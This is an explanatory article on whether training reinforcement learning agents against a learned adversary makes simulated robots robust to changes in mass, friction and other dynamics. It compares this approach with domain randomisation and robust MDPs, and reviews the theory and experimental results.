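# Does training against an adversary make reinforcement learning agents robust to changed environments?

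## Domain shift, adversaries and domain randomisation

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program, called an agent, by trial and error. At each step, the agent observes the state of its environment (for a simulated robot, mostly the angles and speeds of its joints), chooses an action (how hard to drive each joint) and receives a reward, a number that scores the step. The agent's rule for choosing actions is its policy. The transition function gives the next state, or the probability of every possible next state, for each state and action. In a physics simulator, it includes all the mechanics, such as gravity, the weight of the limbs and the friction of the floor. One run from start to finish is an episode, and the sum of its rewards is the return. Training adjusts the policy over many episodes to increase the return.

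This procedure does not prepare the agent for a different environment. *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* (Pinto, Davidson and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of Walker2D, a simulated two-legged figure with six motorised joints, which learns to walk on carpet and then has to walk on ice. The return in training depends only on how well the figure moves on carpet. Training therefore does not penalise a gait that relies on the carpet's grip, but on ice the same push of the foot may make the walker fall. A domain shift is a difference of this kind between the environment where an agent trained and the one where it is used or tested. *Action Robust Reinforcement Learning and Applications in Continuous Control* (Tessler, Efroni and Mannor, 2019) points out that reinforcement learning normally assumes there is no such shift, so it is unclear what a policy will do once the robot is slightly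 heavier or lighter.

Some shift is unavoidable for physical robots, because most of them learn in simulation. *The Reality Gap in Robotics* (Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues, 2026) lists the reasons. Simulators use simplified models of contact between surfaces. Mass and friction are hard to measure, and they change as parts wear. Battery voltage drops under load, so a joint may deliver less force than it did in simulation. A policy can even score well in simulation by exploiting the simulator's errors. The paper distinguishes the reality gap, which is the difference between simulation and the real world, from the performance gap, which is the difference between the returns that one policy earns in each. The reality gap can't be removed entirely, but a robust policy can still have a small performance gap, and the methods that follow aim for this.

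Friction and mass are only part of what can change. *RobustRLlib* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes shifts in dynamics (how the world responds to an action), observations, actions as the machine carries them out, rewards, timing, and "semantics", such as the look of a scene or the location of a goal. The experiments with adversaries mostly concern dynamics.

### Three objectives

Write π for the policy and P for the transition function. The expected return in one environment is

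J(π, P) = E[ r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … ]

where r₀, r₁ and r₂ are the rewards at successive steps, E is the average over whatever chance enters the episode, and γ is a number, usually just below 1, that makes later rewards count a little less. Ordinary reinforcement learning looks for the policy with the highest expected return in the one environment P₀ that the designer has built:

maximise over π: J(π, P₀)

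Domain randomisation replaces that environment with a family of them. The designer picks the quantities to vary, say friction and the mass of the torso, and a range for each. Let ξ stand for one particular choice of values. At the start of every episode the training program draws a new ξ, most often with equal probability across the range, and the agent has to cope with it. The objective is now an average:

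maximise over π: the average, over draws of ξ, of J(π, P(ξ))

*Robust Reinforcement Learning using Adversarial Populations* (Vinitsky, Du and colleagues, 2020) describes two weaknesses of domain randomisation. The designer has to know which quantities are uncertain and choose sensible ranges for them. A policy can also reach a good average by performing worse in some settings to perform better in others, which is not what most people mean by robust.

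Worst-case methods drop the average. Here the designer specifies an uncertainty set U, the collection of environments over which the policy should hold up, and looks for the policy whose lowest return within that set is as high as possible:

maximise over π: the minimum, over P in U, of J(π, P)

This approach requires no probabilities, which is useful when the designer doesn't know how often the floor will be icy. But Schott, Delas and colleagues (2024) warn in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Through Adversarial Attacks and Training* that if the set of environments is extremely large, the policy has to work equally well in all of them and ends up choosing every action with equal probability.

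Finding the worst environment in a realistic set is also far too much computation in most applications. In adversarial training a second learner, the adversary, does the searching. It disturbs the agent during training, and its reward at each step is the agent's reward with the sign reversed. With ν for the adversary's policy and R(π, ν) for the agent's expected return while that adversary is at work, the objective becomes

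maximise over π, minimise over ν: R(π, ν)

Whatever one player gains the other loses, so this is a zero-sum game.

A solution of the game is an equilibrium: a pair of policies, π\* and ν\*, from which neither player can gain by changing its own policy alone. In symbols, for every alternative π and ν,

R(π, ν\*) ≤ R(π\*, ν\*) ≤ R(π\*, ν)

The right-hand inequality is the useful one for robustness because it guarantees that an agent with the policy π\* gets a return of at least R(π\*, ν\*), whatever the adversary does. This guarantee holds only for disturbances that the adversary had the power to produce. In some games, an equilibrium exists only if the players may randomise. In rock-paper-scissors, for example, any fixed choice loses to another.

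In practice the guarantee is weaker still, because training only approximates the equilibrium. Pinto and colleagues judged that finding the equilibrium exactly would take too much computation for a robot with continuous movements. Their method, RARL, alternates between training the agent against a frozen adversary and training the adversary against the frozen agent. This may or may not end near an equilibrium.

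### Two gaits

To see how much the objectives can differ, suppose the walker can learn only two gaits. The fast gait earns 100 on normal ground and 20 on slippery ground, and the careful gait earns 80 and 60 respectively.

| | Normal ground | Slippery ground | Average at equal odds | Average at 90 to 10 | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast gait | 100 | 20 | 60 | 92 | 20 |
| Careful gait | 80 | 60 | 70 | 78 | 60 |

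Training on normal ground alone produces the fast gait. With domain randomisation, the gait depends on how often the ground is slippery. If half the episodes are on slippery ground, the careful gait wins by 70 to 60. If one in ten is, the fast gait wins by 92 to 78. The two gaits tie when two thirds of the episodes are on normal ground. So the designer in effect chooses the gait by choosing how often each surface comes up, possibly without noticing.

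The careful gait has the better worst-case return, however likely slippery ground is. If an adversary can choose the ground, the careful gait on slippery ground is also an equilibrium, because neither side would gain by switching. The agent's return of 60 would fall to 20 if it switched to the fast gait, and rise to 80 if the adversary switched to normal ground.

On normal ground, the careful gait earns 20 less than the fast gait in every episode, even if the slippery ground never turns up. This loss grows as the adversary gains more ways to change the environment. For example, the adversary might also be able to choose wet ice, on which the fast gait earns 0 and the careful gait 5, while the walker can also stand still and earn 10 on any surface. Standing still then has the highest worst-case reward, so the most robust policy does not walk.

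### What an adversary can do

Random pushes during training would be much simpler to arrange than an adversary, but they are unrelated to the agent's weaknesses. The push that would topple the walker when it is off balance rarely comes up, and pushes in opposite directions tend to cancel over many steps. With a fixed disturbance, such as a constant pull on the left foot, the agent can learn to compensate for that pull and nothing else. Pinto and colleagues reject both options for roughly these reasons and use an adversary that learns.

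Such an adversary adapts as the agent improves, so a defence against its earlier pushes is no longer enough. It also responds to the current state, so it can time its pushes in ways that random noise would match only by luck. In Pinto and colleagues' experiments on a task where a cart has to balance a pole, the adversary pushed an already tilted pole further over when the cart stood still. When the cart was moving fast under an upright pole, the adversary pushed in the direction of travel, so the cart had to speed up even more to stay under the pole and risked running out of its bounds. A push the other way would have been less effective, since the agent could have recovered by slowing down.

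The designer caps the adversary's strength. At zero strength the method is ordinary reinforcement learning, while an adversary with unlimited force can make every episode a failure, and then the agent has nothing to learn from. Besides its strength, the designer has to decide where the adversary may act:

- It can apply forces to the body. For Walker2D, Pinto and colleagues let the adversary push on both feet, and for HalfCheetah, a two-legged runner, on the feet and the torso. The designer chooses these points and can aim them at parts of the robot that seem vulnerable.
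- It can interfere with the agent's actions. In the version that Vinitsky and colleagues use, next state = f(s, a + αā), where s is the current state, a the agent's action, ā the adversary's action, α the adversary's strength and f the simulator's physics. In their experiments the agent's actions ran from −1 to 1 and the adversary's from −0.25 to 0.25. They applied the two limits separately, because with a limit on the sum the agent could have cancelled the adversary by always pushing at full power.
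- It can falsify the agent's observations, as a faulty or hacked sensor would. The physics stays as it was, and as Schott and colleagues note, the false reading matters only if it changes what the agent decides to do.
- It can choose the simulator's settings, such as friction or mass, and so pick the environment in which the agent trains. This is domain randomisation with an opponent in place of the dice. Some versions reward the adversary for the agent's regret, the gap between the best return attainable in an environment and the return the agent gets there.

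Tessler and colleagues describe two further ways for an adversary to interfere with actions. In one, the adversary takes over completely with probability α at each step, which they compare to a sudden shove. In the other, the robot carries out (1 − α)a + αā, a mixture of the agent's action a and the adversary's action ā, which they compare to a constant opposing force such as extra weight. The comparison with weight is suggestive but limited, because an adversary that acts through the motors can do only what the motors can do. Vinitsky and colleagues say that the environments where an agent is later tested may lie outside what their own adversary can imitate.

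### The mass and friction grid

The usual test of robustness to domain shift is run without the adversary. Researchers train an agent at the simulator's standard mass and friction, freeze its policy, and run it under many combinations of altered mass and friction. They usually plot the average return for each combination on a heatmap, with mass on one axis and friction on the other. An agent that has learned one narrow gait gets high returns only near the standard values, while a robust agent gets them across a wide range.

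Test ranges differ between papers, so their heatmaps are hard to compare. Vinitsky and colleagues scaled torso mass and friction by factors of 0.7 to 1.3 for Hopper, a one-legged robot. For HalfCheetah and the four-legged Ant, they scaled torso mass by 0.5 to 1.5 and friction by 0.1 to 0.9. They also added eight harder tests for each robot, in which some surfaces (parts of the body, sometimes the floor) had the highest friction in the range and the others had the lowest. Tessler and colleagues varied mass in one of their tests, again with no adversary and with values the agent had not met in training.

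A comparison with domain randomisation on such a grid needs care, because Vinitsky and colleagues trained their randomised agent on exactly the ranges of mass and friction that made up the grid. An agent trained against an adversary has practised with an opponent but not with a heavier torso or a slicker floor. The researchers gave the randomised agent this advantage on purpose, so that their own method would have a strong rival, and the eight harder tests serve partly to reduce that advantage.

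Pinto and colleagues expect adversarial training to work because they hypothesise that a policy robust to all disturbances will also be robust to changes between training and test. The hypothesis draws on an idea from control theory that an error in the model of a robot acts like an extra force on the robot. High friction, for instance, resembles a force at the point of contact that opposes the motion. If so, an agent that can withstand the worst forces should also withstand those produced by a changed floor.

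The adversary's forces are bounded and act only where the designer allows. The adversary also responds to the agent's mistakes, which a change such as ice does not. The agent may have learned to handle that opponent and little more, so its robustness may not carry over to an environment without one. *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning with Risk Sensitivity and Critic Consistency Regularization* (2026) compares a new method with RARL both under environmental distribution shifts and under adversarial perturbations.

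## Which changes an adversary can stand for: the theory

If a modelling error acts like an extra force, one line of algebra shows that robustness against an adversary carries over to a changed environment without one. Let v be the lowest return that the policy π gets against any adversary within the designer's limits. Let P′ be a changed environment, and suppose that some adversary ν′ within those limits could push the simulated robot so that it moved exactly as it would in P′. The agent would go through the same episodes in both cases and collect the same rewards, so

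J(π, P′) = R(π, ν′) ≥ v

We still have to check whether a suitable ν′ exists and whether training produces an agent with a high v. A low v is of little use. For example, the walker that stood still to be safe on wet ice was guaranteed a return of only 10.

### From H-infinity control to learning

Pinto and colleagues credit the view of modelling errors as forces to Başar and Bernhard, who treated H-infinity control as a game. H-infinity control is a branch of engineering that designs controllers for the worst disturbance instead of a typical one. Write w₁, w₂, … for the disturbances at successive steps and z₁, z₂, … for how far the machine strays from where it should be. For a machine that starts at rest in the right place, an H-infinity controller guarantees that

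z₁² + z₂² + … ≤ κ² (w₁² + w₂² + …)

whatever the disturbances are, and the designer looks for the controller with the smallest κ. In the game, one player chooses the controls to keep the left side small. The other chooses the disturbances to make it large, but pays for the force. RARL and its successors cap the force instead of charging for it.

Control engineers also have an exact version of the claim that an error acts like a force, called the small-gain theorem. Suppose the error turns deviations into forces, as an unmodelled spring would. If the sum of the squared forces is always less than 1/κ² times the sum of the squared deviations, the error can't make the deviations grow without limit.

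In *Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2000; longer version 2005), Morimoto and Doya replaced the engineer's calculation with learning. Their program estimated the value of each state and used it to work out both the best control and the worst disturbance. They tested it on a motor-driven pendulum. When the task was to hold the pendulum upright and the physics was linear, the learned policy matched the analytical solution from H-infinity theory. On the nonlinear task of swinging the pendulum up from below, the policy still worked after changes in weight and friction that made ordinary reinforcement learning fail. Robustness therefore carried over to changes that no adversary caused, though on a very simple machine.

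### A cart and its adversary

Take a cart of mass m on a straight track without friction. The agent pushes it with a force u between −1 and 1, and the adversary adds a force w between −α and α. In the simulator the cart's acceleration is (u + w)/m. The real cart has mass m′ and no adversary, so its acceleration is u/m′. The two are equal when

w = u(m/m′ − 1)

At full force, u = 1, the adversary can supply this w only if m/m′ lies between 1 − α and 1 + α. With α = 0.25, the real mass can be anything from 0.8 to 1.33 times the simulated mass. The range is wider for an agent that pushes more gently, because the effect of a wrong mass is proportional to the force. If the agent never uses more than half its force, the same adversary covers masses from 0.67 to 2 times the simulated one.

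Vinitsky and colleagues gave their adversary this same relative strength. On a cart driven at full force, such an adversary could not reproduce either end of their torso-mass range for HalfCheetah, 0.5 or 1.5. The comparison is rough, since a running robot is not a cart and the torso is only part of its weight. But it suggests that good results at the edges of a mass and friction grid need an explanation other than strict equivalence.

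The formula for w contains u, so the adversary needs u, which is how hard the agent is pushing at that moment, to compute w. In RARL, both players observe the state and act at the same time, so the adversary can learn to predict the agent's usual action in each state but not the random variation around it.

An adversary can stand for friction only at low enough speeds. Suppose the real track exerts a drag of −cv on a cart with velocity v, and the simulated track exerts none. The adversary can imitate this drag by setting w = −cv, but only while c|v| is at most α. An agent that pushes at full force would approach the speed 1/c, where the drag cancels the push. With α = 0.25, the adversary can imitate the drag only up to a quarter of that speed.

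Several errors also have to share one force limit. For a cart that is heavier and has drag as well, the adversary needs

w = u(m/m′ − 1) − cv(m/m′)

If the cart is 1.25 times as heavy and the agent pushes at full force, the extra mass alone takes 0.2 of the available 0.25. The drag cv can then be at most 0.0625. So an adversary that covers the extra mass and the drag separately may not cover the corner of the grid where they occur together.

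### Errors that no permitted force can imitate

Ice is harder for the adversary to stand for than extra mass. If the ground can transmit a force of at most g, a full push of 1 moves the cart with only force g, so the adversary has to supply w = g − 1. With α = 0.25, it can do this only if g is at least 0.75. Ground with less grip lies outside the set, at least for an agent that pushes at full force.

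Delays are harder still for the adversary to imitate. If the motor carries out each command one step late, the adversary has to replace the present force with the previous one, so w is the difference between them. That difference reaches 2 when the agent switches from full forward to full reverse. A delay stays within the set only if the agent changes its force by less than α from one step to the next.

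A stronger adversary would help in these cases, but not when the error acts in a direction that the adversary can't push. *Zero-shot Transfer of Reinforcement Learning Control Policies for the Swing-Up and Stabilization* (Xu and Tran, 2026) gives the equations of motion for a laboratory cart with a pole hinged to it. The motor drives the cart and moves the pole only indirectly. In the equation for the pole's angular acceleration, the motor's term contains the factor cos θ, where θ is the pole's angle from upright. When the pole is horizontal, cos θ is zero, and the motor has no immediate effect on the pole's rotation at any voltage. Hinge friction still slows the pole in that position. In other positions the motor can turn the pole, but it also moves the cart, and the ratio between the two effects never matches the ratio that hinge friction produces. An adversary that works through the motor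 therefore can't imitate a stiff hinge.

Pinto and colleagues' adversary for this task pushes on the pole in two directions, and when the pole is horizontal, a vertical push can imitate a change in mass. More generally, they argue for giving the adversary "super-powers", meaning ways to affect the robot that the agent lacks, including sudden changes of friction or mass. An adversary that can change the mass directly doesn't have to imitate the change with forces, but the designer then has to know beforehand that the mass may be wrong.

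### Robust Markov decision processes

The cart's adversary is a special case of a model called the robust Markov decision process. An ordinary Markov decision process is the standard mathematical description of an environment for reinforcement learning. It consists of states, actions, rewards, and a transition function in which the next state depends only on the present state and action. In the robust version, the transition function can be any member of a given set, called the uncertainty set. Zouitine, Bertoin and colleagues (2024), in *Time-Constrained Robust MDPs*, trace the usual form of the robust model to two papers from 2005, one by Iyengar and one by Nilim and El Ghaoui.

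The basic algorithm is robust value iteration. It starts from any guess v₀ at how much reward the agent can still collect from each state, and improves the guess in sweeps:

vₙ₊₁(s) = max over a, min over p in U(s, a), of [ r(s, a) + γ · average of vₙ(s′) ]

Here r(s, a) is the reward for action a in state s, U(s, a) is the set of permitted probabilities for the next state, and the average is over next states s′ drawn with the probabilities p. The agent takes the action whose worst permitted outcome is best. Each sweep multiplies the largest error in the guess by at most γ, so the values converge to the highest return the agent can guarantee from each state.

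This proof usually relies on an assumption called rectangularity, which allows the worst case at each state and action to be chosen independently of the others. Schott and colleagues explain that researchers adopt it to keep the problem tractable. The search for the worst environment then splits into many small searches, one for each state and action. Without rectangularity, a choice of p in one state restricts the choice in another, so the algorithm can no longer work state by state. Zouitine and colleagues also class Tessler and colleagues' method, in which the adversary interferes with the agent's actions, as a rectangular process.

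### Protection against impossible worlds

Under rectangularity, an uncertain physical quantity can take unrelated values from one step to the next. Zouitine and colleagues give the example of a pendulum with uncertain mass and rod length. A real pendulum's mass is unknown but constant, so an agent that prepares for the mass to change between steps is guarding against environments that can't exist.

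Suppose the cart has to travel a distance D as fast as possible and stop just short of a wall. The quickest way is to push forward at full force for the first half of the distance and brake at full force for the second. This works for any constant mass. A heavier cart slows down less quickly, but it also reaches the halfway point at a lower speed, and the two effects cancel exactly.

The rule ends in a crash against an adversary with α = 0.25 that pushes forward all the way. The total force is 1.25 while the agent accelerates, as if the cart weighed 0.8m, but the total braking force is only 0.75, as if the cart weighed 1.33m. To stop in time, the agent has to start braking after 37.5% of the distance. Even if nothing pushes the cart, the agent has to keep to speeds from which it could stop with a braking force of 0.75, because the adversary might push at any moment. It therefore starts braking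 after about 43% of the distance and takes 8% longer than necessary. This caution would make sense against gusts of wind, but if only the mass is uncertain, the agent is guarding against a cart that becomes two thirds heavier when braking starts.

Zouitine and colleagues propose a limit on how fast the environment can change. They describe the environment by a list of settings ψ, such as mass and rod length, and require that

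‖ψₜ₊₁ − ψₜ‖ ≤ L

The adversary now chooses a small change to ψ at each step instead of a new ψ. If the agent can observe ψ, a version of robust value iteration still converges. An agent on a real robot usually can't observe ψ, and in that case Zouitine and colleagues don't guarantee convergence, or even that there is an optimal policy based on the current state alone.

For that case they prove only a limit on how fast the worst-case return can change as the environment changes. When rewards lie between 0 and 1, the worst-case return changes by at most γL_P/(1 − γ)² + L_r/(1 − γ) per step, where L_P and L_r limit how much the transition probabilities and rewards change in one step. This bound is very loose. With γ = 0.99, L_P = 0.001 and rewards that don't change over time, it allows a change of 9.9 per step. Returns can only range from 0 to 100, so after eleven steps the bound allows any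 possible change.

Zouitine and colleagues trained agents on five simulated robots using two adversarial methods, RARL and M2TD3, each with and without the limit. The adversary controlled three physical settings, and with the limit, a setting needed at least 1,000 steps to cross its whole range. They tested each agent against a new adversary that changed the settings slowly, then on a grid of 1,000 fixed combinations of settings, where they recorded the worst and average returns. In the scores below, 0 is the result of ordinary training and 1 is that of M2TD3.

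| Training | Slow adversary | Worst fixed settings | Average over fixed settings |
|---|---|---|---|
| RARL | −0.08 | 0.33 | −0.30 |
| RARL with limit | 1.46 | 0.92 | 1.53 |
| M2TD3 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| M2TD3 with limit | 2.90 | 1.02 | 2.91 |
| Domain randomisation | 1.47 | 0.52 | 1.68 |

The slow adversary favours the agents trained with the limit, since that is what they trained against, so the fixed settings are the fairer test. In those settings, the limit nearly tripled M2TD3's average score and left its worst score almost unchanged, as one would expect if much of the original caution was unnecessary. But the worst-case scores vary widely between the ten training runs, and the result doesn't hold for every robot. On Ant, M2TD3 with the limit did no better than ordinary training in the worst case (−0.06), while M2TD3 without it scored 1.

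### What the guarantee requires

In the argument, v is the agent's lowest return against any permitted adversary. Training produces only one adversary, which may not exploit the agent's worst weakness. The agent's return against that adversary is therefore at least v. The two are equal at an equilibrium, but otherwise the return can be far above v, so a good score against the trained adversary is weak evidence that v is high.

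Alternating training may never produce a robust agent. In rock-paper-scissors, an agent that always plays rock meets an adversary that learns paper, so the agent switches to scissors, the adversary switches to rock, and so on. Every round of training looks like progress, but some opponent can always beat the agent completely.

One check is to freeze the finished agent and train a new adversary against it. The agent's exploitability is how much the new adversary can lower its return. Zouitine and colleagues did this for every agent in the slow-adversary test, training each new adversary for five million steps. They considered whether a weak adversary had made the agents look better than they were, and report that its training had converged. This makes the scores more credible, although an adversary that has stopped improving may still have missed a more damaging strategy.

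Pinto and colleagues start from a softer aim than the strict worst case. They want a high conditional value at risk, which is the average return over the worst few per cent of cases. An earlier method looked for those cases by varying friction and mass and selecting the worst runs. In RARL, the adversary searches for them, and its force limit replaces the percentage, because a stronger adversary finds worse cases. The two correspond only loosely, so a designer can't convert a force limit into a percentage.

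Even an exact equilibrium guarantees nothing outside the uncertainty set, where the agent may do well or fail at once. For example, the agent controlling the cart in front of the wall plans for a braking force of at least 0.75 and, to save time, leaves no safety margin. If worn brakes deliver only 0.7, a cart travelling at the highest speed the plan allows will hit the wall.

### Guarantees for domain randomisation

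Theorists who study domain randomisation bound a different quantity, the agent's regret (its shortfall from the best attainable return) in the real environment. In *Understanding Domain Randomization for Sim-to-real Transfer*, Chen, Hu and colleagues (2021) prove that this regret can be small even though the agent never trains there.

Their proof depends on the agent having memory. If the walker with two gaits can remember its last few steps, it can test the ground first, losing 2 points, and then choose the better gait. It would earn 98 on normal ground and 58 on slippery ground, a regret of 2 on each. Domain randomisation with both surfaces equally likely finds the policy with the best average score, and so the lowest total regret. The test-first policy has a total regret of 4, so the policy that domain randomisation finds has a regret of at most 4 on either surface. The careful gait, by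 comparison, has a regret of 20 on normal ground.

The same reasoning works for any finite number M of equally likely environments. If some policy has a regret of at most C in every one of them, the policy that domain randomisation finds has a regret of at most M × C in each. Chen and colleagues then construct policies with low regret that learn about the environment while acting in it. With H for the number of steps in an episode and constants left out, they obtain these bounds:

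- When any two of the environments differ clearly, by at least δ in the probabilities of the next state for some state and action, the regret is at most D · M³ · log(MH) · log²(SMH/δ) / δ⁴, where S is the number of states and D is explained below. It grows only with the logarithm of the episode's length.
- When environments may be almost alike, the regret is at most D · √(M³ · H · log(MH)). The loss per step still shrinks as episodes get longer. No method can do much better in general, since for any policy there are sets of environments with a regret of about √(DMH).
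- When there are infinitely many environments, as with a continuous range of friction, the return has to vary smoothly around the real environment. The bound then grows as the chance of drawing an environment close to the real one shrinks, so very wide ranges weaken the guarantee.

All three results assume that the real environment is among the randomised ones, that there are finitely many states and actions, and that training finds the best possible policy. They also assume the agent can get from any state to any other in at most D steps on average. Chen and colleagues defend this last assumption with the example of a mechanical arm, which can always return to an earlier position. The assumption suits walking robots less well, because a robot that falls while testing the ground may not get up again. Chen and colleagues show that without this assumption, the regret can grow in proportion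 to H, the worst rate possible.

The bounds are also too loose to predict anything about a typical experiment. With ten values each for mass and friction, M is 100 and M³ is a million. Ignoring constants, the bound for similar environments is then below H, the most any policy could lose, only if episodes last well over a million steps. Episodes for simulated walkers usually last about a thousand. Xu and Tran add that, as far as they know, every bound of this kind requires, at a minimum, that the number of actions be finite, whereas the motor of their cart accepts any voltage between −10 and 10. The theory does explain why memory matters. An agent that sees only the present state, like those in RARL, can't work out which environment it is in and adapt.

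A designer with recordings from the real robot can use them to choose the ranges. In offline domain randomisation, the designer first looks for the distribution of simulator settings that makes the recorded movements most probable, and then trains the agent on settings drawn from it. Fickinger, Bendahi and Russell (2025), in *Statistical Guarantees for Offline Domain Randomization*, prove that with more and more data the fitted distribution closes in on the true settings. They assume that:

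- the real robot corresponds to some setting of the simulator, and the search covers a bounded range of settings;
- the simulator's probabilities are bounded and change continuously with the settings;
- every recorded movement has at least some minimum probability under every candidate distribution;
- the recorded steps are independent samples from the same distribution;
- only the true settings can explain the data.

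Under these conditions, the probability of a large error goes to zero. If the fit to each recorded step also changes smoothly enough with the candidate distribution, the estimate converges with probability one.

Fickinger and colleagues examine how realistic these assumptions are. Requiring a minimum probability, for instance, rules out ordinary Gaussian noise, but they show that a weaker condition is enough for the first result. The assumption about the data matters most in practice. Recordings of a cart that hardly moves contain almost no information about drag, because drag depends on speed. The estimate then converges only to the set of settings that explain the recordings equally well, and they can't say how large that set is. If no setting matches the real robot, the procedure finds the best available fit, which may still be poor.

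These theorems concern the fitted distribution, not the agent's return. In the limit the distribution also shrinks to a single point, so the agent trains in only one environment. That is ideal if the simulator can reproduce the real robot, but otherwise the agent loses the variety in training that might have made it robust to the mismatch.

### Robustness without an adversary

Maximum-entropy reinforcement learning, an ordinary training method, provides some robustness. It rewards the agent for doing the task and also for the entropy of its policy, which measures how randomly it chooses actions. The agent therefore keeps using several ways of doing the task. *Maximum Entropy RL (Provably) Solves Some Robust RL Problems* (Eysenbach and Levine, 2021) illustrates the benefit with a robot arm that pushes a puck to a goal. Training without the entropy bonus produced a policy that always took the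 same route, and when the researchers put an obstacle on that route, the puck almost always hit it. The maximum-entropy policy used many routes, and the puck often got past the obstacle.

They also prove a guarantee. Let r be the reward that the designer cares about and T the number of steps in an episode. The agent trains on a different, pessimistic reward:

(1/T) log r + entropy of the next state

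The logarithm gives low rewards more weight, and the added term favours places where the outcome of an action is already uncertain. Eysenbach and Levine show that a high score on this objective puts a lower bound on the agent's score for r, including the entropy bonus, under the worst transition function in a certain set. The set contains every transition function whose average difference from the original, over the states and actions that come up in an episode, is within a budget. An adversary could therefore make large changes in a few places or small changes everywhere. If the number of actions is finite, the budget is at least the policy's total entropy over the episode, so a larger entropy bonus gives a larger set.

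The theorem's assumptions limit what it means for robots. The reward must be positive, and the entropy of the next state must be finite. A simulator with continuous positions and no noise fails the second condition, because it gives exactly one next state for each action. Computing the pessimistic reward also requires knowing the transition function, unless the noise is the same everywhere. The theorem gives only a lower bound, and it does not guarantee robustness for the reward the agent trained on. Eysenbach and Levine found robustness in their experiments only with fairly large entropy bonuses. Schott and colleagues consider such methods suitable for smooth uncertainties but usually not for abrupt changes in dynamics.

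The result still matters for judging experiments, because an agent trained with a large entropy bonus may be partly robust even without an adversary. To credit an improvement to the adversary, researchers have to compare agents trained with the same bonus.

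## Experiments with one learned adversary

Researchers test an agent trained against an adversary in three ways: in the unchanged simulator, with an adversary still disturbing it, and under changed physics with no adversary. Only the third test measures whether the agent is robust to changed environments. Most papers plot the return from this test without giving exact figures.

### RARL

Pinto and colleagues start with two neural networks with random weights, one for the agent and one for the adversary. Each round of RARL then goes as follows:

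1. Both networks act on the simulated robot, and the program records the states, actions and rewards.
2. The program updates the agent's network with these records and leaves the adversary's as it is. It repeats steps 1 and 2 a fixed number of times.
3. Both networks act again, now with the improved agent.
4. The program updates the adversary's network, using the rewards with the sign reversed, and leaves the agent's as it is. It repeats steps 3 and 4 a fixed number of times.

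The updates used trust region policy optimisation (TRPO), which limits how much a single update can change a policy. Training lasted 100 rounds for InvertedPendulum, the cart-and-pole task, and 500 rounds for Walker2D, HalfCheetah, Hopper and Swimmer. The adversary pushed on the middle of the pole in InvertedPendulum, on the foot in Hopper, and on the centre of the body in Swimmer, a chain of three links that moves through a thick liquid.

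Results vary a lot from one training run to the next, so the researchers trained 50 agents per task and compared them with agents that TRPO had trained alone. The best agent from each method earned these returns in the unchanged simulator:

| Task | TRPO alone | RARL |
|---|---|---|
| InvertedPendulum | 1000 ± 0 | 1000 ± 0 |
| HalfCheetah | 5093 ± 44 | 5444 ± 97 |
| Swimmer | 358 ± 2.4 | 354 ± 1.5 |
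| Hopper | 3614 ± 2.2 | 3590 ± 7.4 |
| Walker2D | 5418 ± 87 | 5854 ± 159 |

In the example of the two gaits, robustness reduced performance on normal ground. Here the best RARL agents earned at most about 1% less than their ordinarily trained counterparts, and on HalfCheetah and Walker2D they earned 7% and 8% more. Ordinary training may often get stuck on a mediocre gait, and the adversary's pushes may force the agent out of it. The figures after ± describe a single selected agent and don't show the spread between training runs. Averaged over all the runs, RARL did better on Hopper and Swimmer too, although its best agents there were slightly worse. It seems to have helped mainly the weaker runs on those two tasks.

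In the adversarial test, Pinto and colleagues froze each agent and trained an adversary against it. The RARL agents did better, but they had trained against very similar adversaries.

To test the agents under changed physics, the researchers varied the mass of the torso (or the pole), then friction, then both together for Hopper and HalfCheetah. They left out Swimmer because neither change affects it much. RARL agents earned more reward than TRPO agents over a wider range of masses and frictions, and in most combinations of the two. The adversary's behavior in Hopper supports the idea that forces can stand in for changed physics. It pushed against gravity when Hopper's foot was on the ground, which reduced friction, so the agent got some practice with slippery ground even though the floor never changed.

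These results are reported only as plots, and they compare RARL only with ordinary TRPO. Training with an adversary beat training with no disturbance, but the experiments did not test whether random pushes or domain randomisation over mass and friction would have worked as well. A higher return at standard settings also raises scores across the whole plot, so part of RARL's lead on HalfCheetah and Walker2D may reflect a better gait rather than a more robust one. In Zouitine and colleagues' later test on fixed settings, RARL agents scored lower on average than ordinarily trained agents.

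### Is random noise enough?

Mandlekar, Zhu and colleagues, in *Adversarially Robust Policy Learning*, included random disturbances as a comparison. Their method, ARPL, has no second learner. At randomly chosen steps, the program computes a disturbance directly from the agent's network:

δ = ε · gradient of ‖μ(s)‖² with respect to s

Here μ(s) is the agent's average action in state s, and ε sets the strength. The gradient points toward nearby states where the agent would push harder, and the program shifts the robot's state in that direction because harder pushes can make a robot unstable. Unlike a learned adversary, the program doesn't plan ahead, so it can't give up a small advantage now to make the robot fall ten steps later.

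ARPL can disturb mass and friction in the same way, but then the policy has to take them as inputs, and a real robot usually can't measure them. The random version drew new values between 0.5 and 1.5 times the standard ones. This resembles domain randomisation, except that the values could change within an episode. The adversarial version also began with a random draw, then shifted it along the gradient.

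Both versions did much better than ordinary training when tested on a grid of altered masses and frictions. The adversarial agents tended to get somewhat more reward than the random ones, but Mandlekar and colleagues conclude that the benefit of the adversarial part is unclear. They also compared only the best of 15 agents of each type, chosen by learning curve, because many runs turned out badly.

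They also measured how hard the agents pushed. In the cart example, an adversary of fixed strength can represent a wider range of masses if the agent pushes gently, which is a reason to expect robust agents to use less force. On InvertedPendulum, the average squared force fell from 1.413 with ordinary training to 0.028 with random disturbances and 0.015 with adversarial ones. On Walker2D, the corresponding figures were 15.2, 9.2 and 8.7. But on Hopper, the figure was 4.6 for the agent trained against an adversary and 2.2 for the ordinary one, so pushing gently can't be the only way to become robust.

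*Robust Reinforcement Learning for Shifting Dynamics During Deployment*, by Stanton, Fakoor and colleagues at Amazon and New York University, has better controls. It uses soft actor-critic (SAC), a popular maximum-entropy method that trains a second network, the critic, to estimate the return that will follow each action. The adversary shifts the next state before the critic evaluates it, so the agent learns from outcomes slightly worse than the real ones. The adversary is a linear function of the state and the action, and it can shift the next state by at most e⁻⁵, or about 0.007, after the states are scaled.

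Stanton and colleagues trained ten agents per task for three million steps. They compared adversarial training with plain SAC and with SAC plus random shifts, and gave every agent the same entropy bonus, so that bonus alone can't explain a difference between them. They used two adversaries, drawing one at random for each episode to prevent cycling, so the design isn't strictly one against one. They took the idea of using more than one adversary from Vinitsky and colleagues, whose single adversaries had not reliably produced robust agents.

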